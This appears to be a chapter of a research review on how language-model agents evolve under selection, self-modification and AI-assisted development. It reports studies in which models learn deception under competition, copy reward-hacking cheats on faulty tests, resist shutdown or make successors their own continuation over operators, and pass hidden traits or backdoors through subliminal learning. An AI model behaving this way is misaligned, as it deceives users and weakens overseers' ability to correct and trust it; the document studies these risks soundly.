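Language models don't copy themselves by default. A person, or software with access to the model's weights, has to give a command to copy them. The copy is exact, so it stays identical to the original until somebody retrains it or changes its instructions. Researchers who want to watch language models evolve therefore have to arrange the copying. They usually copy the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before each task, and leave the weights unchanged.

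### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed models' weights by training the models to win over an audience, then counted how often the models misled it. They use the title to mean competitive success that reduces alignment.

The experiment had three settings. In sales, a model read a description of an electronic product on Amazon and wrote a pitch for it. In elections, it turned a candidate's biography into a campaign statement, and on social media it turned a news article into a post. Each setting had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are small and have public weights. For each item a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people each gave their thoughts and chose one. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played all 20, using a different short biography for each.

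El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept whichever of two versions most of the audience preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each simulated person would think of the two versions. They then had each trained model compete against its untrained original and used GPT-4o to flag harmful messages.

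In the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The models behaved this way even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

The gains and the harms are on different scales. "6.3% more sales" means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the original, where 50% would be a tie. The harms are relative changes, mostly in rates that started out very low:

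| Harm | Model and training | Messages flagged before | After | Relative change | Contests won by the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales claims | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% | 55.9% |
| Election disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% | 52.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% | 52.4% |
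| Social media disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% | 57.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | Qwen, text feedback | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% | 57.5% |

In two of the headline pairs, the figures also come from different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive claims by only 5.7%, and the 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama, not Qwen.

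The social media result for Qwen is solid. Disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, and three separate passes of the GPT-4o check agreed closely. The sales result for Llama is much weaker. Deceptive pitches rose from about 23 to about 27, but in two of the three passes the rate was 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole 14.0% increase comes from the other pass. Of the ten combinations of a model and a kind of harm, nine got worse on average. The exception was Llama on social media, where it became more popular while its disinformation fell by 15% or 29%, depending on the training method.

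A simulated audience can show which messages a language model prefers when it plays a shopper or a voter. El and Zou found that the persuasiveness of Llama's sales pitches carried over to real people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But neither audience received the product. A customer who buys a phone case because the pitch says it is silicone, when the description doesn't, can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, but add that simulated buyers may become realistic if people leave their shopping to AI agents.

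The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town, instead of by biographies. The trained models won by similar or larger margins. Populism and deceptive sales claims still rose, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Models can therefore become more persuasive without becoming more harmful in every way, so the result is less general than the paper's title suggests.

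### Markets that pay for the wrong thing

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that met all three of Lewontin's conditions. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of one of the five most profitable agents' prompts.

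One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other market ignored mistakes and charged 1 unit per token of output. There, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Claude does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so selecting for shorter answers also made them less accurate.

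The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have been scheming. The researchers also ran a neutral version, replacing two randomly chosen agents each round. Accuracy rose there too, from 38% to 67%, although with ten runs this could have been chance. Claude may tend to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. If so, that tendency, rather than selection, caused part of the rise in the first market, and selection in the second market had to overcome it.

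Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless agents to the selfish systems Hendrycks describes. The comparison is fair if "selfish" is meant in the evolutionary sense, since these agents spread at their customers' expense. But they could spread only because the customers kept paying for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten.

Agents can also adapt to competition by rewriting their own instructions, without anyone copying or dropping agents. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, and the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. After one round, the agents reflected on the result and revised their instructions. When the rules allowed deception, Qwen's share of contracts won rose from 12% to 56%, and it made more false claims.

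Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means one that no rival strategy can invade once it is common, but a single revision can't test that. The agents were also deceptive to begin with, since between 84% and 94% of their single-round bids contained a falsehood even when the rules did not mention deception. And because the client can't check claims and never suffers the consequences of hiring a bad contractor, honesty has little chance of being rewarded.

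### When cooperation spreads

Other experiments use games in which a group does better if its agents help one another, but each agent can gain by holding back. In Vallinder and Hughes (2024), *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, 12 agents took turns to donate, and each recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated others. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

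Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first generation gave away at least half of its resources on average in those three runs, and slightly less in the other two. GPT-4o agents grew less generous in all five runs. So the same rule of survival had opposite results with different models, and sometimes with the same model. However, Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral comparison, and they note that Claude may simply write more generous strategies each time it revises old ones.

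Cooperation also lasted in two experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which agents meet in pairs. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* followed 50 GPT-4o agents through 100 generations of copied and altered prompts. Cooperation persisted in every network of neighbours, but was much more stable in some than in others. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a tendency to cooperate survived selection among 12 agents. Repeated meetings in pairs probably help, because an agent can withhold cooperation from only the partner that cheated it.

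That is much harder in a large anonymous group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that used one of three models and was instructed to be either selfish or group-minded. Users tended to copy the choices of others who earned more. In one game, each assistant could keep a unit or contribute it, and the game doubled all contributions and shared them equally among the group. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 2 units, compared with 1 if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only half of its own unit in a group of four, and about 0.03 of it in a group of 64.

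After 2,000 generations of this game, 40% of users still had group-minded assistants when playing in groups of four, compared with 11% in groups of 64. In the groups of 64, total earnings were only 4% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. Results were similar in a game about harvesting a shared resource, where 56% of users had group-minded assistants in small groups and 19% in large ones. In a game about preventing a disaster, selfish assistants dominated in both small and large groups, but large groups still did much worse.

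Small groups help because their makeup varies more by chance. If half of all users are group-minded, about one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of such users, and its members earn enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 almost always includes selfish users, who take advantage of the others.

The size of the whole population can have the opposite effect. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which six players start with 40 units each and may contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may wipe out what they have kept. They measured what five models earned in various combinations, then calculated which model would spread if agents imitated higher earners.

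Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed its exact share of 20 units. Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. If one Qwen agent plays with five Gemini agents, the pool reaches 118, which is 2 units short of the target. With a 90% risk of catastrophe, each agent then has a 10% chance of keeping its remaining units, so Qwen can expect to keep 2.2 of its 22 and each Gemini agent 2.0 of its 20. If these six are the whole population and agents imitate the most successful one, the others copy Qwen, even though its missing contribution made the group miss the target. In a larger population, other groups made up of six Gemini agents meet the target and keep 20 units each, so imitation favours Gemini.

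Huynh and colleagues found that the favoured model changed in this way at moderate and high risk when the population had seven or eight agents instead of six. When the population was a single group and the risk was 90%, the populations that selection favoured reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. The favoured model could change if selection was weak or the researchers removed one of the five models, so these results do not rank how cooperative the models are in general.

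Together, the two studies suggest that cooperation does best in many small groups that people can compare. Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts became uncooperative when selection acted on individuals but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups. A company that rewards the best agent on each team may therefore get worse teams than one that rewards the best team.

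Agents can behave very differently depending on what happens to those that lose. In the simulations in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9–14% of agents' actions when they had to compete to survive. When all of them survived but only some could reproduce, the attacks stopped.

### Cheating that spreads by example

A trait can also spread without anyone copying or removing agents. Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred agents into a simulated mathematics conference. According to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), one agent found a way to earn credit for proofs that established nothing. Some agents adopted the method and others reported it, but the organisers read the complaints only after the contest had collapsed.

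*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread, with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Of those that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

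An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one still copied it, perhaps because it showed them how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the example had no label, but 82% did when the system had already accepted it. Vaid suggests that this is one reason the whistleblowers at the mathematics conference failed.

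Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem spread from neighbour to neighbour until 30% of agents cheated, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents did.

All the agents had fixed weights, and nobody kept or dropped them according to their results, so this was imitation, not natural selection. It could still lead to selection if a developer trained the next model on work that had passed the tests, because the cheats would be in the training data. Vaid leaves open whether that would cause lasting harm.

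### Who writes the rule of success

Vaid also found that a single sentence about the rule could prompt the first cheat. When agents working alone read that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents on teams who had neither that sentence nor examples to copy, 4 of 68 cheated.

In each of these experiments with language models, the researchers decided what counted as success. El and Zou's audience could not check claims, and one of Pilgrim and colleagues' markets had no penalty for wrong answers. Such experiments can show what a given rule favours, but not which rule customers, developers and governments will apply.

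A rough calculation from the arithmetic markets suggests how often customers must notice mistakes for careful agents to do better than quick ones. Suppose a market charges agents 1 unit per token and fines them *F* for each wrong answer. The careful agents used 443 tokens and were wrong 6% of the time, so a question costs them 443 + 0.06*F* on average. The quick agents used 160 tokens and were wrong 90% of the time, so a question costs them 160 + 0.9*F*. The careful agents do better once *F* is above about 337, provided the market pays enough per answer to keep them in business. If an agent pays 1,000 for each mistake a customer notices, customers have to notice about a third of all mistakes. If they notice fewer, the quick agents spread, even though every customer would rather have the right answer.

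## Experiments in which models change themselves or train other models

Other researchers have let models change themselves or one another instead of making them compete. It matters what a model can change. People can delete new instructions, but new weights carry over to every model that developers build from them, and nobody can tell what is different just by reading the weights.

### A model that writes its own training data

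*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a language model writes the data for its own fine-tuning. The model reads a short passage and writes five sets of notes, mostly facts that follow from the text. Software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each set. The copies then answer questions about the passage without seeing it, and the software trains the original model to write more notes like the set that produced the copy that answered best.

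The model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, while adding the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write better notes, the model reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it scored with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The lead was larger when the model was trained on 200 passages at once, at 43.8% against 39.4%, a difference of about 43 of 974 questions.

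SEAL also improved performance on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. A smaller model chose from a menu of options how to transform the examples and which training settings to use. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, or from eight successful attempts out of 40 to 29. The attempts covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because they knew them to be solvable with the right settings. A configuration designed by people solved all eight.

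Of the six decisions in training, the model shaped the data and, for the puzzles, some of the settings. People chose the passages, supplied the questions and answers, set the method for updating the weights, and decided when to stop. Testing each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, which made the process slow, and the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could also write its own test questions, so that SEAL could learn from text that comes without questions. This would give the model control over much of its own grading. If it misread a passage, it could put the same mistake into both its notes and its questions, and still score well. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a model's plan for changing itself could in principle be any program. Both projects, however, restricted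 the plan to data and settings, and used a fixed rule for updating the weights.

### A program that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes a coding agent's code but not its model's weights. This is the program described earlier that cheated on a test for invented tool calls, but its main experiments were about ordinary coding. It starts with one agent, made of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and working methods. The agent reads records of its failures, proposes an improvement, and edits its code to produce a new agent, which then takes a coding test.

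Zhang and colleagues kept every version of the agent that ran and could still edit code, however low it scored, and gave each some chance of reproducing. The best agent on one benchmark had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that line before it produced the best agent.

Over 80 rounds, the share of problems the agents solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves finer editing tools and began making several attempts at a problem and having a model pick the best. When the original agent made all the modifications instead of its improved descendants, the gains soon tapered off. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for recursive improvement, because it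 suggests that better agents were also better at making the next change.

The improvements also worked with a newer model. The researchers had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the problems when run in the best agent, compared with 19.0% in the original agent. A developer could therefore transfer the improvements to the next model by reusing the agent's code, without any training.

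People chose the benchmarks, the underlying model and the number of rounds. They also wrote the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents, which the agents could not edit. Zhang and colleagues left rewriting the underlying model's training to future work, partly because of the cost. A run took about two weeks even without this step.

Successors have loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system from the same year called Hyperagents made the procedure for modifying agents editable as well, with reported gains in several domains.

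### What models write when nobody sets a score

People chose the targets for both 2025 systems. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) set no target and let six models rewrite their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted the draft or declared that it had finished. The model wrote its own tests and judged the results, usually with a limit of 20 rounds. The weights did not change, so deleting the prompt would have restored the original model.

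Stroganov ran each model three times in each of three modes, for a total of 54 runs. In one mode, the model had no assigned goal and was free to do nothing. In another, its task was to create a happier version of itself, and in the third, a better version. The model decided what "happier" or "better" meant. The table gives the number of runs in which the model declared that it had finished.

| Model | Left free | Happier | Better | All runs |
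|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |
| Total | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 31 of 54 |

The choice of model affected the results more than the mode did. Claude Opus usually stopped within three rounds and discarded 72% of its drafts, whereas GPT-4o discarded under 4%. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 rounds, and it still hadn't stopped. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words, but its wording kept changing.

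To test whether the changes had any effect, Stroganov generated fresh answers under the old and new prompts and had the same model compare them blind. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. GPT-4o's changes made no detectable difference in any of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1's new prompt won three of 18 comparisons and lost eight, mostly because the answers had become wordier. Opus won seven of ten, but mainly because of its first prompt. Even adding a first prompt didn't help reliably across the five models tested, as a self-written prompt beat no prompt in only nine of 16 comparisons.

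None of the models mentioned in their notes on these changes that the result of a single test conversation might be due to chance. A developer that let such a model approve its own updates could therefore receive many favourable reports about changes that had no effect or did harm.

Models left free to rewrite their own prompts mostly restated values they already had. In an average run, 91% of the prompts contained words connected with helpfulness, 67% contained words connected with curiosity and 63% contained words connected with honesty. These figures are upper limits, because the search also counted accidental matches inside other words. A search for words about domination, deception and seeking power found nothing. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without any rewriting. The prompts each model had written for itself were closer to its own answers than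 to any other model's.

This is mildly reassuring, but a prompt that praises honesty is poor evidence of honest behaviour, and three runs per condition is a small sample. The same weights also produced every draft, so they could pull each one back towards the same values, much as reviewers limit drift by comparing each model with the original specification. This source of stability would be missing if each model trained the next, because the weights would change too.

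### What models choose for their successors

A model that helps build its successor may treat it as a replacement, a tool or a later version of itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether this depends on what the model has learned to call "I". They fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of several self-descriptions. For example, one set identified the model with its weights, and another with its goal, whatever that goal was. The dialogues covered what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but Hao and Ho filtered out statements about what it wanted or ought to do.

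This produced 30 variants, 25 of which appear in the main results. Hao and Ho then presented the variants with hypothetical proposals. One would permanently end something about the model, such as its current weights, without affecting its work. Another would copy the model with no practical benefit. In a third, the model had already built a more capable successor and had to choose whether to train the successor as its own continuation, to answer to the old model, or to follow the human operator. The table gives averages over the five models.

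| What the model learned to call itself | Rejected ending that thing, compared with the untrained model | Said an identical copy was itself | Approved copying itself | Made the successor its continuation | Had the successor follow the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | – | under 1% | 15% | 4% | 96% |
| Its weights | +45 points | 70% | 53% | 11% | 85% |
| The process now running | +52 points | 0% | 24% | 10% | 86% |
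| Its model family | +27 points | 39% | 42% | 48% | 43% |
| Its goal | +8 points | 80% | 43% | 44% | 46% |
| Its preferences | +24 points | 83% | 45% | 43% | 41% |

The models became more resistant only to some changes. Those identified with their model family, for instance, became more willing to accept every change except the end of the family. Self-description also affected how models answered questions about being shut down. The variants identified with their weights approved the shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but 18% of the time if the replacement was an unrelated model. The untrained models approved about half the time in both cases.

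The results on successors are the most relevant to control over training. Models that identified with their weights or their running process could not continue in a successor with new ones, and they nearly always left the successor to the operator. When the successor could share the model's family, goal or preferences, models left it to the operator less than half the time. Models did not have the option of refusing to build the successor, which Salib predicts some systems would do.

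Hao and Ho also let each model adjust the successor's training data, which contained six groups of examples, one for each self-description. The trained models gave extra weight to their own group 67% to 88% of the time. But untrained models also favoured one of the groups 67% of the time, though they could have left the shares equal. If they had chosen which group to favour at random, each would have come up about 11% of the time. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed which group a model favoured much more than whether it favoured one at all.

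Some of this may only reflect a preference for statements like the ones the models had learned. Models that identified with their running process chose their own group 69% of the time, even though no successor could be that process. Hao and Ho try to rule out this explanation with another question, in which the successor could inherit the thing the model identified with, a belief about it, or both. Models that identified with their preferences passed on the preferences themselves 96% of the time and almost never passed on a mismatched belief. But the untrained models passed on their preferences 98% of the time, so these results give no evidence that the new self-description caused the choice.

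Hao and Ho stress that every choice in the study was hypothetical. The models picked from a list and had no tools or access to weights, and the researchers trained each variant only once. A model that has learned to write "I am my goal" may answer a questionnaire consistently but behave quite differently in a long engineering task. The study is good evidence that a few plain statements about identity can change a model's stated choices. Hao and Ho also point out that the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic set out how their models should behave don't settle what a model's "I" refers to. Other studies, including two from 2024 that Hao and Ho cite, report that some models act strategically to evade oversight or to keep training from changing them, which is relevant to active loss of control.

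### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also influence its successor without anyone, including the model, choosing the result. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. Software discards any reply that contains anything except numbers. The researchers then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names cats.

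Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical account of why a shared starting point helps. A simplified version applies when the teacher's weights differ from the original by only a small amount, *d*. On a given input, let *J* be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the output. The student starts from the original weights, so its output differs from the teacher's by about *Jd*. One training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

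*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

*d* · *s* = *η*|*Jd*|²

If the student has the same starting point as the teacher, imitating the teacher on any input moves the student closer to it or, at worst, no further away. The argument fails for a student with a different starting point, because its weights relate to its outputs differently. The argument also does not guarantee that any particular trait will pass on, since the student might come to resemble the teacher in other ways.

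Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction. The student learns a similar shift because the shift helps it predict the teacher's numbers. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of its new preference. This also explains why transfer between different models is difficult, since they represent the same idea in different ways. A direction taken from OLMo made that model worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had produced.

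Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of adjusting all the weights. The effect also depended on context. In one test, the student named wolves 50% of the time under the system prompt used in its training but only 13% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9%.

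Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, weaken the claims that subliminal learning needs LoRA and that teacher and student must start as the same model. They produced the effect while adjusting all the weights of a small model, and they also found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, though it was usually much weaker. Among the small Pythia students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, the median gain was 35 percentage points when teacher and student began as the same model, 6 points when they had the same initial weights but were pretrained on the same text in a different order, and 0.8 points when both the weights and the order differed. The gap was smaller in a second family of models, with gains of 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points for models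 with different initial weights and pretraining text.

Tang and colleagues also tested a form of training in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Developers commonly use such probabilities to train smaller models from larger ones. The student acquired the preference more consistently this way, and after less training. The student wrote text that did not mention the animal, but the teacher still gave slightly higher probabilities to words related to it, and the student learned to do the same.

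Subliminal learning matters to an argument about selection because it is a form of inheritance that people can't easily inspect. Suppose Alder has an unnoticed bad habit and writes practice problems for Birch, which starts from the same pretrained weights. The engineers could read every problem, find nothing wrong, and still pass on the habit. If their tests of Birch also missed it, the habit could persist for several generations without helping any model compete. Starting Birch from different weights would probably reduce the risk, though it would cost far more than fine-tuning an existing model. Some risk would remain. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering.

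The inheritance is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tracked preferences for 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, and found that a student often acquired preferences related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the original one. A developer that tested Birch only for Alder's exact habit could therefore miss a related one. Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that others have passed on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. The paper's method identifies hidden traits from the change in the student's weights, so an auditor could use it to check for them without the training data.

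### Separating a choice from an inheritance

These experiments measure different things, so their results aren't interchangeable. Hao and Ho's percentages describe models' answers, which might not predict what a model would do with real control over training. Stroganov's models did act, but only on text that anyone could read and delete. The SEAL and subliminal learning experiments changed weights, so they are better evidence about what a successor would inherit. However, SEAL's model was optimizing a score that people had set, and the teacher models in the subliminal learning experiments had no part in the decision to train on their output.

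Suppose a model that identifies with its goal helps train a successor, and the successor has the same goal. The model might have chosen data to cause this, or the goal might have been passed on through data the model wrote for some other reason. The two cases need different remedies, because removing the model's discretion over the successor would prevent only the first.

An experiment could separate the two by combining the existing designs. Researchers would have one of Hao and Ho's variants write two sets of training data on the same neutral subject, telling it for only one set that the data would train its successor. They would then fine-tune identical students on each set and compare them with students trained on data from the untrained model. If both sets passed on the goal equally well, the model's choices would not be needed to explain the result. If the goal passed on more strongly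 when the model was told about the successor, its choices would have made a measurable difference to another model's weights.

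## How far AI systems already take part in their own development

AI developers now use their own models at every stage of building new ones, and most of what outsiders know about this comes from the developers. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic has published the most detailed figures.

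### How much of the work Claude does

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also reported that daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level. Claude's share had been over 80% in May, according to *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

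The amount of code has risen 45-fold, but research has not become 45 times as fast. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and AI made it instantaneous, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues on the forum LessWrong that this bottleneck also limits how much code is needed. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, twice as many projects would need only twice as much. A 45-fold rise therefore suggests that engineers are using code for things they would once have left undone, and much of this extra code is probably worth less. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's model.

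The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was producing so much code. A company in that position can hire more reviewers or accept slower progress, but it is cheaper to let models do the reviewing or to review less.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's overall AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision, according to the Associated Press' *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). It does not mean that Claude chose what to work on. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that Claude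 at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but was fully autonomous in none of it.

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the worry behind the index as a shift towards AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The 26% figure doesn't measure that shift directly, because a model can carry out a whole experiment without any say in why the company wants the result.

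IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI involvement in its research. Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated each kind on a scale, devised by the research group Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

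One Claude model graded the work of others, partly from records that Claude may have helped write. The grades could be biased in either direction. Written records probably capture an agent's actions better than an engineer's thinking, which would inflate Claude's share, but a strict grader might mark a task down for a single human correction. The list of tasks also dates from July, so it may leave out work that people did in February and have since stopped doing. Anthropic could check the grader by having staff rate a random sample of tasks without seeing its answers. A modest bias would not explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the 26% could easily be off by several percentage points.

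### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined whether this help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that it probably was. It estimates that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

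Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached its estimate. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

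Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier results or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Part of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at the Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

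*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. This is a judgement, because there was no comparable company without Claude to measure against. On the simplest reading, the estimate implies that Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI assistance, instead of twice. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

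In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of employees provided little evidence of how much AI helped them, partly because the sample was small and partly because people are bad at estimating this. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

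Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check that finding or the reasoning behind the 80% figure, and they have little way to tell which parts of training have sped up most. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication would not remove all the doubt.

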